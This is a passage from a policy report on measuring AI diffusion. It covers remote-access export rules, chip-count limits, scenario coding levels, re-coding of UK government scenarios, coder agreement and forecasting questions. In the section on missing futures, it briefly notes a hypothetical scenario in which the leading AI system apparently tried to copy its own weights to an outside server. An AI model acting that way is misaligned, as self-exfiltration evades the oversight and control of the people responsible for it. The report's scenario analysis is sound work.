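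The replacement took effect on 19 November 2026. The table compares it with the original, based on Morrison Foerster's account.

| | January 2025 rule | November 2026 rule |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | Three groups covering the world | Licences for countries on older control lists, plus Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand |
| Quantity | National and company caps | A threshold for remote access |
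| Remote use | Limits on training the largest closed models for outsiders | A licence if a data centre gives companies from China or other embargoed countries more than 12 million TPP |
| Model weights | Control on the largest closed models | None |
| Enforcement | Never | In force, with public comments open until 19 January 2027 |

The new threshold equals about 760 H100s. It applies to data centres anywhere in the world, and those that share work as a single system count together. Operators that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence or may face export restrictions. In its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the bureau says it wants to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get around existing restrictions.

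In August, before the rule came out, Tom's Hardware's *New US export controls reportedly target Chinese access to remote AI servers* called the plan a "cut-down AI diffusion rule". That description is fair for the country lists, but the new rule goes further than the old one on remote access.

### What chip counts can and cannot measure

TPP is a better unit for national access than chip count because it lets an author add up different chip models. If a future chip had a TPP of 40,000, for example, the national cap would cover about 20,000 of them instead of 50,000. The total is also observable in principle. The bureau set up a public dashboard showing how much TPP it had licensed to each country, but last updated it on the day the rule appeared in the Federal Register.

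The number of chips licensed for a country can differ from the number actually there. Chips exported before 2025 didn't count towards the cap, and nobody could count smuggled ones. Chips also stopped counting if their owner lost or resold them. If smugglers moved 5,000 H100s from a middle-group country to China, and the owner reported them lost, the country could import 5,000 replacements while the originals kept running in China.

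The number of chips in a country also doesn't measure the computing power available to its people. A Brazilian company could rent a cluster in Texas without adding to Brazil's total, and a data centre in Brazil might serve mostly foreign customers. A scenario about who can train models therefore needs a separate figure for rented compute, broken down by the customer's home country. The November rule does this for companies from embargoed countries, but it would miss a customer that rented 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected data centres.

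A cap in TPP also limits a country only relative to richer rivals. Because training gets more efficient every year, the cap doesn't keep the country below any absolute capability tier for long.

Open model releases can make a country's tier almost irrelevant, because one buyer could get 1,700 H100s without a licence, which is more than enough to run many copies of a model like Kimi K2.6. Chip quantity suits questions about training models or running them at very large scale, while the access regime suits questions about who can obtain a model at all.

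### Moving Singapore between tiers

Singapore was in the middle group. The table shows how hypothetical steps would have changed its limit at the end of 2026 if the Diffusion Rule had stayed in force. The second and third rows each build on the row before. The figures leave out small orders and foreign companies with universal authorisations.

| Event | Limit in TPP | H100s |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore stays in the middle group | 790 million | 50,000 |
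| Its government gives full assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| One local company also gains national validation | 5.85 billion | 370,000 |
| Singapore moves to the top group | No national cap | No national cap |
| Singapore moves to the bottom group | Refusal presumed | Few or no new chips |

The limit rises more than sevenfold before Singapore changes group. A scenario that recorded only "middle group" would leave out this increase, so the author should record the limit as well.

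Singapore joined the middle group on paper in January 2025, but the cap never blocked a sale because the bureau dropped enforcement before companies had to comply. In November 2026 Singapore became one of five countries for which sellers newly need a licence, unless the buyer has a US parent. A coder who relied on the published rules would record a national cap for 22 months, while one who relied on enforcement would record no cap. The coding sheet for access regimes can already handle this case because it has separate fields for the rule and for actual access.

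Changing a country's tier mainly affects new purchases. If Singapore moved to the bottom tier in 2027, the chips in its data centres would keep running, and the country would fall behind gradually as others bought newer ones. Moving up would also take time to matter, since companies would have to build data centres and find electricity for them. A scenario should therefore give one date for the rule change and a later one for the change in installed computing power.

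## Combining the measures into levels for a scenario set

If each of five scenarios has a lag, a number of actors, a cost and an access regime, the set contains 20 values, and more if the author adds a second date or capability tier. Few readers can keep 20 values in mind while they test a policy. The author can combine them into a single score, keep a short list of separate values, or define a few named levels that each require a certain value on every measure.

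### One score, separate values or named states

Statisticians call a single score built from several measures a composite indicator. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008), from the OECD and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, discusses the arguments for and against using one. A single score is easier to interpret than many and attracts attention from the press and policymakers, but it can hide a serious failing on one measure, and people may disagree about the weights. The handbook describes, without taking a side, a dispute between "aggregators", who think a summary figure can capture something real, and "non-aggregators", who would leave the measures as a list because they consider any weights arbitrary.

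For AI diffusion, the case against combining the measures into a single index is stronger than the case for it. In the two invented worlds below, each measure has a level from 1 (narrow) to 4 (wide).

| | Lag | Actors | Cost | Access | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| World A | 4 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| World B | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Averaging the measures can give two worlds the same level, 3 in this example, even when access differs between them. In world A, a government keeps the best system to itself, but a dozen developers are close behind and one of them publishes an equally good model ten weeks later. In world B, seven companies sell their systems to anyone, and open-weight models follow after six months. A hospital can buy the best system today only in B. A university that wants to study the weights waits ten weeks in A and six months in B.

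A geometric mean, which multiplies the levels and takes the fourth root, gives A a lower score of 2.6. That penalises the uneven world, but a reader still can't tell from the score which measure is low. Both kinds of mean also treat the levels as quantities when they are only ranks. For example, going from one developer to two may matter far more than going from nine to ten.

Separate values avoid these problems but take longer to read. They can also hide who has what. If ten countries have enough chips and ten have access to the best models, these could be the same ten countries or twenty different ones.

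FEWS NET's *What is the IPC?* describes a scale of hunger with five named phases, which governments and aid organisations share. Analysts classify an area as in famine if at least 20% of people have an extreme lack of food, acute malnutrition reaches 30%, and two people in every 10,000 die each day. If the evidence is clear for only two thresholds but suggests that the area probably meets the third, they still classify it as a famine, but "with reasonable evidence" instead of "with solid evidence". The two labels indicate the same severity and differ only in certainty, a distinction that is useful for scenario coders too.

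A scenario author could define a state as meeting only some of the thresholds, such as those for three of the four diffusion measures. Alkire and Foster, two economists who measure poverty, use a similar "dual cutoff", with one threshold for each kind of deprivation and another for how many deprivations make a person poor.

Named states suit famine because its measures are causally linked. FEWS NET explains that long and severe food shortages raise malnutrition and eventually deaths. Lag, actors, cost and access are more weakly linked. For example, a government can restrict access while costs are falling, so many plausible worlds will fall between the states. It is best to record the four values for each scenario and use the states as starting points for new scenarios, where the author can choose every value.

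### An illustrative four-level table

The thresholds below are illustrative. They refer to the best general-purpose system on the date of coding, including unreleased systems where there is evidence of them. A value on a boundary belongs to the lower level.

| Level | Lag of open-weight models | Developers near the frontier | Follower's training cost | Who can use the best system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
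| 1. Gatekeeper | 24 months or more | 1 | $1 billion or more | Only its developer or a government |
| 2. Club | 9 to 24 months | 2 to 4 | $100 million to $1 billion | Vetted users or allies as well |
| 3. Market | 3 to 9 months | 5 to 9 | $1 million to $100 million | The public, through a service |
| 4. Commons | Under 3 months | 10 or more | Under $1 million | Anyone, with the weights |

"Near the frontier" means within eight ECI points of the best model. The cost is for a whole training programme run without the leader's weights. If the author instead used the price of running a downloaded model, publishing weights would raise both the cost level and the access level.

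Each cut should change somebody's decision. The lag cuts match adaptation buffers of different lengths. A government that needs two years to pass a law and staff a regulator can wait until a capability appears if the lag is two years, but has to start earlier if the lag is shorter. The nine-month cut is the time that the hospital group at the start of this report needs to replace vulnerable software. If the lag is under three months, a company that updates its software every quarter would need emergency updates. According to Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, better forecasts also lengthen the buffer because defenders can start before the capability exists.

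If only one developer is near the frontier, its government can order a pause without worrying that a rival will overtake it, which is no longer true once there are two. A fifth developer makes mutual checks much harder to arrange and a shared inspectorate more attractive. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) argues that controlling development and diffusion becomes less feasible as the number of developers grows. It calls for more work on adaptation, meaning measures that reduce the harm from a given level of diffusion. This argument supports setting a cutoff between levels somewhere, but putting it at ten developers is a judgement.

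The cost thresholds mark changes in whom a government would have to watch. Above $1 billion, it can concentrate on a few rich companies and states. Between $100 million and $1 billion, many more can pay, so it should also check who rents large clusters. Below $100 million, it would need general rules that cover companies it has never heard of. Below $1 million, universities and criminal groups can pay, and the government's money would do more good spent on defences than on monitoring. Toner similarly argues that export controls could limit who builds the largest clusters but can't stop someone from stacking eight chips in a basement.

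The first access cut determines whether an ally's security agencies can use the system. The second determines whether a small clinic must pass a check to buy it, and the third whether anyone can still withdraw it.

By these rules, lag was at level 3 in late May 2026, since most estimates for open-weight models were between four and eight months. Actors were also at level 3, with six developers. Access was at level 2 because only selected partners could use Claude Mythos Preview, and the level for cost is unknown. The present therefore doesn't fit a single state either, but its levels give readers a baseline, which the UK scores lack.

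### Re-coding the 2026 scenarios

The next table applies the same rules to the five scenarios that the Government Office for Science published in June 2026. "Inferred" means the text supports the value without stating it. A cell is blank if the text gives only a comparison with no starting point, such as "the gap has narrowed".

| Scenario | Office's score (1 to 5) | Lag | Actors | Cost | Access |
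|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 3 | Blank | Blank | Blank | 3, inferred |
| Open Frontier | 5 | Blank | 3 or 4, inferred | Blank | 3, inferred |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | Blank | 2 or 3, inferred | Blank | 3, inferred |
| Transformation Economy | 1 | 2 | 2 | Blank | 3 |
| Take-Off | 2 | Blank | 1 or 2, inferred | Blank | 1 |

Half of the 20 cells are blank, and only four contain values stated fairly directly in the text. The 3s for access are inferred on the assumption that companies sell their best systems to the public, since AI is in wide commercial use in those scenarios and the office mentions no rule about who may buy it.

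Open Frontier reaches only level 3 for access despite its top score for distribution. Its open-weight systems are good enough for most applications, but proprietary ones still "drive cutting-edge research", so the public can't download the most capable systems. Open Frontier would reach level 4 if a coder interested in ordinary business use chose a lower capability tier.

The number of actors in Take-Off depends on whether China's national programme falls within the eight-point limit. The office describes China as "close behind" in the summary and "still catching up" in the narrative, and both phrases are consistent with a position inside or outside the limit.

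The re-coding ranks Transformation Economy above Take-Off, reversing the office's order. Take-Off has the higher distribution score, but one partnership controls its best systems, and Transformation Economy is two levels higher for access and at least as high for actors.

Choosing different weights for the measures would not easily restore the office's order. Suppose Take-Off's missing lag were between three and nine months, which would put it one level above Transformation Economy on lag, and the two scenarios tied on actors and cost. Take-Off would then rank higher only if lag counted for more than twice as much as access. A lag that short is also unlikely to last, because notable developers in Take-Off have stopped publishing model weights. A measure that counted countries near the frontier could favour Take-Off, but an author who wants to count countries should record them separately.

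The reversal matters when a department wants to test a plan against a difficult scenario. If the plan relies on British companies being able to buy the best AI, an official who picked the scenario with the lowest distribution score would test it against Transformation Economy, where it could work. Take-Off seems milder by that score but would be the harder test, because British companies would have to wait months for each new system.

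### Which futures the set covers

A set should also cover enough combinations of diffusion with the other axes. The grid below places both UK sets by their official scores.

| | Distribution 1 or 2 | Distribution 3 | Distribution 4 or 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability 4 or 5 | 2023: AI Disrupts the Workforce, Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge. 2026: Take-Off | None | 2023: Unpredictable Advanced AI |
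| Capability 3 | 2026: Transformation Economy | 2026: Augmented Growth | 2023: AI "Wild West" |
| Capability 1 or 2 | 2023: AI Disappoints | 2026: Slow Burn | 2026: Open Frontier |

The 2026 scenarios range roughly from slow progress with wide distribution to fast progress with narrow distribution. None combines high capability with wide distribution, or slowing progress with continued control by a few companies.

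Correlation puts a number on this pattern. It runs from −1, when one score always falls as the other rises, to +1, when they rise together. If *c* is capability, *d* is distribution, and a bar marks the average over the set, then

*r* = Σ(*c* − *c̄*)(*d* − *d̄*) / √(Σ(*c* − *c̄*)<sup>2</sup> × Σ(*d* − *d̄*)<sup>2</sup>).

For 2026 this gives −6.4/√(11.2 × 8.8), or about −0.64. For 2023 it gives about +0.22.

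Small scoring decisions can change the result a lot. Using the annex's score of 2 for Slow Burn weakens the 2026 correlation to −0.47. Swapping the scores of Take-Off and Transformation Economy, as the re-coding suggests, strengthens it to −0.85. Even assigning the five distribution scores at random would produce a correlation of −0.64 or lower one time in six.

More importantly, these figures describe sets chosen for contrast, so they are not evidence about the world. The correlation still makes results from the set harder to interpret. If a policy works in Open Frontier and fails in Take-Off, it is hard to tell from the set whether capability or distribution made the difference.

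### Is the missing future plausible?

In 2023, the Government Office for Science had a scenario called Unpredictable Advanced AI, which had top scores for both capability and access. In it, open source developers combined several narrow systems into highly capable agents, and some of those developers had left big laboratories because they worried about the concentration of power. The Office merged the scenario into Take-Off in 2026 because, it says, both covered AI systems pursuing goals their makers didn't intend. Take-Off kept that danger but not the openness, so the lack of a scenario with top scores for both may be a side effect of the merger.

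There are reasonable arguments for leaving the combination out. The need for data and compute favours big companies. In Take-Off, AI also automates AI research, so whoever has the best system can use it to extend their lead. A government that saw such a system coming would probably try to restrict it. Five scenarios also can't cover everything.

Fast progress with wide distribution is still a coherent combination, and the office is less sure than it was in 2023 that fast progress keeps distribution narrow. A developer could publish its best model, or hackers could steal the weights, which was one of the office's wildcards in 2023. Take-Off also contains a possible route, since a leaked memo in that scenario suggests that the leading system tried to copy its own weights to an outside server.

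An absolute tier makes the gap harder to defend. In Transformation Economy, the leading systems can do most of a remote worker's tasks from 2029, and open-weight systems are about 18 months behind. If that lag holds, a system with those abilities would become available for anyone to download sometime between mid-2030 and mid-2031. The office gives the scenario a distribution score of 1 for 2030, but a policy that ran until 2032 would have to work under both high capability and wide diffusion.

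The omission therefore looks unjustified in a set that many departments use to test policies, because the combination is plausible and would test exactly the policies that depend on controlling a few suppliers. Adding a sixth scenario would be the best solution. It would take less work to add the publication of the leading system's weights to Take-Off as a shock, which is one of the exercises the office recommends. The other omitted combination matters less for security, but a competition authority might want to restore it, since companies that keep control while progress stalls could still charge high prices.

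### Checking diffusion against the other axes

Morphological analysis can test whether a diffusion level fits the rest of a scenario. *Projections of Earth's technosphere* (2024) builds scenarios for the long-term future of human technology. It scores every pair of values from 0 (inconsistent) to 3 (highly consistent) and removes the inconsistent pairs. The researchers used Anthropic's model Claude to produce arguments but made the final judgements themselves.

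The other five UK axes have two extremes each, or ten values in total. Representing diffusion as four measures with four levels each adds 16 values, which makes 160 pairs to check for conflicts. Representing it as four named states would make only 40. But the separate measures give better answers, because the reason for a conflict usually concerns one of them. The scores here are illustrative.

| Pair of values | Score | Reason |
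|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the best system, and open-weight models are two years behind | 0 | A contradiction |
| Only a government can use a system, and most businesses use that system | 0 | A contradiction |
| Progress is fast, and the lag is under three months | 1 | Followers have to match bigger advances in the same time |
| Security is good, and anyone can download the best system | 1 | Users can remove safeguards, so the protection has to come from elsewhere |
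| Cooperation is close, and ten or more developers are near the frontier | 2 | Shared rules are harder to enforce but possible |
| Capability is high, and adoption is low because few people have access | 3 | Restricted access would explain the low use |

A score of 0 removes a combination, but one that scores 1 should stay, with the author explaining how it could happen. For the third row, the explanation might be that a government pays for an open-weight programme as large as the leader's. The office recognises that the last pair is possible, although its scenarios generally assume that higher capability leads to higher adoption.

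The second row is a contradiction only because both values refer to the same system. In Take-Off, a government has exclusive use of the newest systems while businesses use older ones heavily. Scoring the pair without naming a tier would therefore wrongly remove the scenario.

Pairwise checks can also miss conflicts among three values. Any two of fast progress, a lag under three months, and a replication cost above $1 billion can coexist, but all three require somebody to spend more than $1 billion several times a year and give away the results. An author should therefore read each combination that passes the pairwise checks as a whole and ask who would pay for it.

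### Letting diffusion change during a scenario

A single level for 2030 doesn't show how the world got there, and the measures change in different ways. Access can change overnight. The lag can fall to almost nothing on the day someone publishes a model, but it can't grow by more than one month per month. The cost of reaching a fixed tier falls gradually. At a threefold annual decline, it would take 6.3 years to fall from $1 billion to $1 million.

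The limit on how fast the lag can grow provides a simple check. Let *v* be how many months of the leader's past progress a follower covers in one month. Over a period of *T* months,

new lag = old lag + (1 − *v*) × *T*.

Suppose the open-weight lag was six months in July 2026 and grows to 18 months, as in Transformation Economy, by January 2030. The lag grows by 12 months over a 42-month period, so *v* is about 0.71. Open-weight developers would cover 30 months of the leaders' progress in that time. That seems possible if the two leading companies control most of the data and compute, but the author would have to explain why open-weight developers fell behind after keeping fairly close until 2026.

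Staged release needs two series, one for the level of each system and one for the level of the best system, because the best system's level can stay constant while each system's level changes. Suppose Take-Off's government finishes a system in January 2030, shares it with allies in April and releases it to the public in July. That system moves from level 1 to 2 to 3. But if the government finishes a better one every three months, the best system is always at level 1. A business planning when it can use a particular ability needs the series for individual systems, and a diplomat negotiating for early access needs the series for the best system.

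For less regular changes, the author can add a row for each event. The Government Office for Science suggests that after 2030, in its Transformation Economy scenario, the US could nationalise its leading AI companies and restrict their best systems. The dates and the theft below are invented.

| Date | Event | Lag | Actors | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 2031 | Two companies sell the best systems | 2 | 2 | 3 |
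| March 2031 | The government merges them and keeps their systems for itself | 2 | 1 | 1! |
| September 2031 | Hackers publish the weights of the best system, finished in August | 4 | 1 | 4 |
| January 2032 | The merged company finishes a better system | 3 | 1 | 1! |

The number of actors stays at one after the theft because the people who download the system haven't shown they can train the next one. The theft would probably also make replication cheaper, but any figure would be a guess. By January 2032 the stolen system is five months old, so the lag is back at level 3. The fall in access applies only to the newest system, since everyone who downloaded the stolen one still has it.

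The exclamation marks adapt an idea from FEWS NET's hunger maps, which use one where an area would probably be at least one phase worse without food aid. Here it means that a level depends on a government order. If the order ended, access could return to level 3 the next day, but one developer would probably remain alone near the frontier for much longer.

Analysts should test a policy against every row that falls within its lifetime. The customer-screening law from the start of this report would work in January 2031, but it would have no customers to cover in March, and in September it would miss everyone who had downloaded the stolen weights.

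## Testing the variable and keeping it up to date

A finished diffusion variable needs testing before anyone relies on it. Two people who code the same cases independently should choose the same levels, and the variable should capture what mattered about past events. Forecasters should also be able to bet on its future values and agree afterward on who won.

### Agreement between coders

The simplest measure of agreement is the share of cases on which two coders match, but they would match on some cases even if they guessed. Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, corrects for this:

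κ = (*p<sub>o</sub>* − *p<sub>e</sub>*) / (1 − *p<sub>e</sub>*).

Here *p<sub>o</sub>* is the observed share of matches, and *p<sub>e</sub>* is the share expected if each coder had assigned labels at random but with the same label frequencies. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

In this invented example, two coders decide whether the public may use each of ten AI systems.

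| | B: public | B: restricted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: public | 6 | 1 | 7 |
| A: restricted | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Total | 7 | 3 | 10 |

They agree on eight of the ten, so *p<sub>o</sub>* is 0.8. They would agree by chance on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 of the cases. Kappa is therefore 0.22/0.42, or about 0.52, which is much lower than the raw agreement of 0.8.

Now suppose each coder marks only one system as restricted, and they pick different ones. They still agree on eight of the ten systems, but chance agreement rises to 0.82 and kappa falls to −0.11. The coders never agreed on a restricted system, and restricted systems are the ones a government would most want to identify. A trial should therefore include many restricted systems, even if they are rare in reality.

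Ten cases are too few to prove that a coding rule works. The margin of error on the 0.52 is about 0.6 either way, and would still be about 0.2 with 100 cases. A small trial can still reveal unclear rules. For example, the coders might disagree about Mythos 5.2 inside Claude Security, because any customer can use it but receives only selected outputs. The author should clarify the rule and test it on new cases, since the coders already know the answers to the old ones.

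With four ordered levels, a weighted kappa is better than an unweighted one because it counts a disagreement between levels 1 and 4 as worse than one between 1 and 2. Each measure should have its own kappa, with "blank" counted as a label. If blanks are left out, coders could get a high score by agreeing on the few easy cells while disagreeing about whether the text supports a value in the others.

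### The 2023 axis against late 2026

Coders can agree perfectly on a variable that doesn't measure what it is meant to, so an author should also test the variable against recent events. The access axis that the Government Office for Science built in 2023 is a good candidate for this test because it can be compared with three years of later events.

| Part of the axis | Evidence in late 2026 | Nearer end |
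|---|---|---|
| Who builds the systems | A few US companies lead, and Chinese companies follow within months | Controlled |
| How others use them | Mostly through the developers' services, though people can download strong models | Controlled |
| Investment per model | High and rising at the frontier | Controlled |
| Compute required | High, even for the best open-weight models | Controlled |
| Supply of inputs | US export controls limit China's supply of advanced chips | Controlled |

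A coder would probably have given a score of 1 or 2, at the controlled end. The Government Office for Science had expected a few large technology companies to dominate the frontier over the next few years, and those companies did dominate it. The Office listed this among the "more certain" drivers of change.

But the score would leave out two of the most important facts about 2026. Open-weight models trail the frontier by months, and neither end of the axis accounts for this lag. Some of the most capable systems are available only to vetted organisations. The controlled end covers any centralised service, so the score might not change if Anthropic stopped selling Fable to the public and kept only its vetted customers.

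The open end of the variable rests on the assumption that open models need little compute and are more often run locally. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) describes a counterexample, Moonshot's Kimi K3, which was announced in July. It was by far the largest open-weight model, with 2.8 trillion parameters, too many for a home computer.

The answer also depends on the capability tier. In 2023 the office thought an open model approaching GPT-4 would be a powerful tool for outside developers. In Epoch AI's May 2026 scores, the original GPT-4 has about 126 points and the open-weight Kimi K2.6 has almost 152. A coder rating the diffusion of GPT-4-level abilities would therefore choose the open end of the variable.

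This may be why other observers describe the same period as one of wide diffusion. *Situational Awareness*, an influential 2024 essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, argued that a country could gain a lasting advantage by locking down its laboratories' methods and model weights. A forum post that graded the essay, *Situational awareness a two year scorecard*, concluded that capable AI had diffused instead. That conclusion can be true even if the best systems score 1, but the 2023 axis fails the test because it can't record both.

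### Writing a forecast question

Forecast questions can show which scenario the world is moving towards. In *Future Indices*, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Washington research group, describes trying this in a crowd-forecasting pilot called Foretell. According to Axios' *How crowd forecasting can predict the future*, the pilot used three scenarios for AI and US-China tensions, including one where globalisation breaks down.

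A forecasting question has to specify which evidence counts. "Will China catch up by 2027?" does not, so people would disagree about the answer. According to *China has 'nearly erased' America's lead in AI* (Rogelberg, 2026), a Stanford report found in April 2026 that China had nearly closed the performance gap with the United States. That same month, CAISI put the best Chinese model it had tested eight months behind.

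Good Judgment Open's *Will a Google large language model (LLM) be ranked first* (2025) is much more precise, specifying the leaderboard, the column to read and the time of day. FutureSearch's *Will an open-weight LLM be the single top-ranked/'best' model* (2026) usefully requires the model to lead for at least 25% of the days in 2027, so one good week after a release would not be enough.

Manifold's *[Carlini questions] Delay from the best "closed-source" model release*, from a play-money prediction market, is looser. It defines both release dates carefully but requires a match only "across a diverse range of benchmarks", without naming any. Its baseline is also doubtful, because it gives the delay between GPT-4 and Llama 3.1 405B as two years. GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months later.

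The following question on lag avoids these problems. Its dates and rules are illustrative.

| Item | Wording |
|---|---|
| Question | How many days behind the closed frontier will the best open-weight model be on 31 December 2027? |
| Source | Epoch AI's public ECI table, saved on 31 January 2028 |
| Calculation | Take the highest-scoring open-weight model released by 31 December. Count the days since the release of the first closed model that scored at least as high. If there is none, the answer is zero |
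| Exclusions | Unreleased models and models without a score |
| Unclear access | Use the developer's licence page as of 31 December |
| Missing source | Do the same calculation with Artificial Analysis's index |
| Disputes | Three people named in advance, none of whom made a forecast, decide by majority and publish their reasons |
| Baseline | 191 days on 28 May 2026 |

A question on actor counts could use the same source and date: "How many developers will have a released model within eight ECI points of the best one?" The baseline is six. The question would need rules for counting joint projects and subsidiaries.

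Forecasters should give a range as well as a median. A difference of a tenth of a point on the ECI can change the lag by almost two months, so a forecast of exactly 150 days would be far too precise.

### What forecasters have said

The Forecasting Research Institute runs the largest relevant survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP). *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports the first results from the panel's 339 experts, and the institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) covers a later round. Sentinel, a group that forecasts large-scale risks, has made predictions about Chinese and open models. Manifold has a question on science scores, *Will the gap between open-weights and frontier models on GPQA Diamond*.

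| Source | Question | Forecast | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murphy and colleagues | Average score of the best closed and open-weight models on a set of benchmarks | Expert medians of 35% and 20% for 2025, 50% and 37% for 2027, 70% and 53% for 2030 | Two dates still to come |
| Manifold | Delay from closed to open models in 2027 | Median 6 months, mean 9.3; 26% chance of more than 12 | Not yet due |
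| Manifold | Open-weight models within 7 points on GPQA Diamond at the end of 2026 | 49% | Due within weeks |
| Sentinel | A Chinese model with an ECI score of at least 160 by March 2027 | 73% (range 65% to 80%) | Not yet due |
| Sentinel | Arrival of an open model at the level of Claude Mythos | 15 December 2026 on average; 90% range from May 2026 to May 2028 | Depends on the test |
| Forecasting Research Institute | The US, UK or EU restricts an AI system's first public release on safety grounds | Expert medians of 25% by 2028, 50% by 2030, 75% by 2034 | A US order in June did not count |

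The LEAP experts expected the gap to stay at about 13 to 17 points through 2030. The general public expected less progress overall and thought the gap would shrink to 8 points. Experts who predicted a wide gap mostly cited the money that closed developers can spend on compute and data. Many of those who predicted a narrow gap expected both open and closed models to reach the top of the scale.

The gap between closed and open-weight models appears to have widened on two of the panel's benchmarks, SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) and ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles). In September 2025, the best closed models led the best open-weight ones by about 5 points on SWE-Bench Verified and 15 on ARC-AGI-2. In CAISI's April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by 7 and 33 points. Open-weight models had improved from 1% to 46% on ARC-AGI-2, but closed models had gained more points. The comparison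 is rough because it involves only two models and leaves out the panel's mathematics benchmark.

The LEAP question is also worded inconsistently. Its instructions refer to "the three benchmarks", but its baseline averages four scores because it counts two tiers of the mathematics benchmark separately. Averaging those two tiers first would reduce the baseline gap from 12.8 points to 11.9.

Manifold's question on science scores could resolve "yes" without open-weight models catching up in general. The gap in scores was 8.3 points when its author wrote the question. In CAISI's April 2026 results, GPT-5.5 led DeepSeek V4 Pro by only 6 points, despite the eight-month lag overall. A commenter on Manifold had warned that the question would almost always resolve "yes" if models reached the top of the scale.

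The market on delays had very few traders, so its numbers deserve little weight. It gave a 2% chance to a delay of more than 48 months in 2027, which is impossible by any reasonable measure because open-weight models have already overtaken the closed models of 2023.

Sentinel's forecast for an open Mythos-level model may already have come true. Fasano and colleagues report that GLM-5.3 could build sophisticated attacks without human help about five months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. That is before Sentinel's average date if "Mythos-level" means that ability, but the answer could be different if it means a general score. Even "ECI 160" needs a named source, because Anthropic also calculates ECI scores using its own internal benchmarks, and these aren't directly comparable with the public ones, according to Forecasting AI Futures' *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two*.

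The institute had asked about restrictions on a system's "initial" release. That word excludes the June order that suspended foreign nationals' access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5, because Anthropic had already released both models. The US government's request that OpenAI limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners came before general release but was not an order, so a question on access should specify whether requests count.

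One forecast has clearly failed. Doubleword's *Prediction* extrapolated a trend and predicted that an open model would reach the frontier on 3 December 2026. On that day, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 93 days behind by Raschka's measure. Doubleword's own average lag across 18 datasets had stayed flat at just under five months, which gave no reason to expect it to disappear.

The forecasting platform Metaculus adds little. Its question *Will OpenAI release an open-source language model*, about a top-35 place on a leaderboard by October 2025, was still waiting for a moderator's approval and had no forecast.

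### A schedule for updates

| Indicator | When to update | Where to look |
|---|---|---|
| Lag of open-weight models | Every quarter | The ECI and at least one private test |
| Lag without the leading open-weight developer | Every quarter | The same scores |
| Names of developers near the frontier | Every quarter | The ECI |
| Who may use the best system | After every change | Developers' announcements and government orders |
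| Models that developers are withholding | Every quarter | Developers' safety reports |
| Replication cost | Every year | Prices and training estimates |
| Forecasts | Every year, in the same words | The same panel if possible |

The second indicator shows how much the lag depends on one company. On 28 May 2026, the lag for open-weight models was 191 days, based on Moonshot's Kimi K2.6. Without Moonshot's models, the best open-weight model in Epoch's scores would have been Z.ai's GLM-5.1, which scored just below GPT-5, and the lag would have been 294 days.

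To stop the level from switching back and forth when a value is close to a boundary, an author could change it only after the value has been on the new side for two quarters. This rule shouldn't apply to access, because a government order can take effect overnight.

Asking forecasters the same question again, in the same words, shows how their opinions have changed. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* did this with a question from the panel's first survey.

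### When to revise the definition

A benchmark can saturate, or its test material can leak into models' training data. An author could add a harder test once the best models in both groups score above, for example, 90%. The online tracker *How long until Mythos-level capability is generally available?* gives an example of each problem. Mythos solved every task in the hacking benchmark Cybench, and SWE-Bench Verified fell out of use in February 2026 because its test material had leaked. LEAP's question for 2030 still includes SWE-Bench Verified, so its resolvers may need to use the panel's fallback of asking independent experts.

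When an index revises its old scores, as a later edition of the ECI did for Muse Spark and GLM-5.1, the author should recalculate the whole series from the new edition instead of adding new values to old ones.

**A leader stops releasing its best model.** The public ECI table had no score for Mythos Preview, which Anthropic described in a risk report as its most capable model. On Anthropic's own scale, it was about 8 points above Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, so a gap measured using only public models could be much too small. The author should start a separate series for withheld models, but shouldn't assume that no other model can match a withheld one. Some sceptics quoted by Epoch AI pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks.

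**A developer stops publishing weights.** Meta published the weights of its Llama models but offered Muse Spark, its best model in the May 2026 table, only as a service. The effect won't appear in the lag immediately, because people can still download the older models. The author should note the date, remove the developer from the list of likely future open releases and review any scenario that relies on that developer.

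### Keeping old and new values comparable

When a definition changes, the best solution is to recalculate the old values from the original evidence. This is possible only if the author has kept the scores, release dates and a copy of each edition of the index.

If the old evidence is missing, the author can use both definitions for at least one quarter and link the two series. Suppose a public test gives a lag of 4 months in the first quarter and 5 in the second. The author then switches to a private test, which gives 8 months for the second quarter and 9 for the third. Joining the series without an adjustment would give 4, 5 and 9, and the lag would appear to have more than doubled.

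In the quarter with both tests, the private result is 1.6 times the public one. Multiplying the first value by 1.6 gives a series of 6.4, 8 and 9 months. Adding the difference of 3 months instead gives 7, 8 and 9. Either method could be wrong because the relationship between the tests may have changed, so the author should mark the first value as an estimate.

When benchmarks change, a lag in months is easier to keep tracking than a gap in scores. *How far behind are open models?* sets thresholds on each benchmark, usually every 5 percentage points, and measures the months between a closed model crossing a threshold and an open model crossing it. An analyst can therefore compare lags from old and new benchmarks, though a harder set of tests could still make the lag look longer.

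Cloutier and colleagues instead set the best result of each period to 100. Within one period, Llama 2 scored 39.9 against 75.7 for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and DeepSeek V3 later scored 94.1 against 95.5 for GPT-4o. This scale works for comparing rivals within a period, but it hides how much the best results improved between periods.

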